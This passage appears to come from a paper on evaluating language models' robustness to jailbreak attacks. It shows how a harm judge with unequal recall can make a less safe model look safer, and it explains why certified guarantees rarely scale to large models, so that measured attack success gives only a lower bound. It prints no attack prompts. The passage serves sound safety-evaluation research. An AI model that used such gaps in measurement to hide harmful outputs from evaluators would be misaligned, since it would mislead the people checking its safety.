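The judge can also make a less safe model look safer. Suppose an attack gets harmful answers to 20% of requests from one model and 15% from another. The judge detects only 60% of the harmful answers from the first model, perhaps because they are less direct, but 95% of those from the second. Even without false alarms, the reported rates are 12% and about 14%, so the first model wrongly appears safer. To compare two models, we need to use the same requests, number of attempts and definition of harm, and check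 the judge's errors separately for each model. Even then, the attack may have a higher recall on one model than on the other.

Certificates could limit the effect of unequal recall, but they are rarely available for large language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 positions in a prompt, too many to check. Existing complete verifiers do not scale well to networks of more than a few million neurons. Models that also accept images are exposed to small pixel changes as well. For images, the main certified method that scales to larger networks is randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the radii this method certifies are typically smaller than perturbations that people can't see. Without certificates, an evaluation that confirms harmful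 answers to 9% of requests shows that at least 9% are attackable, but it gives no upper limit below 100%.
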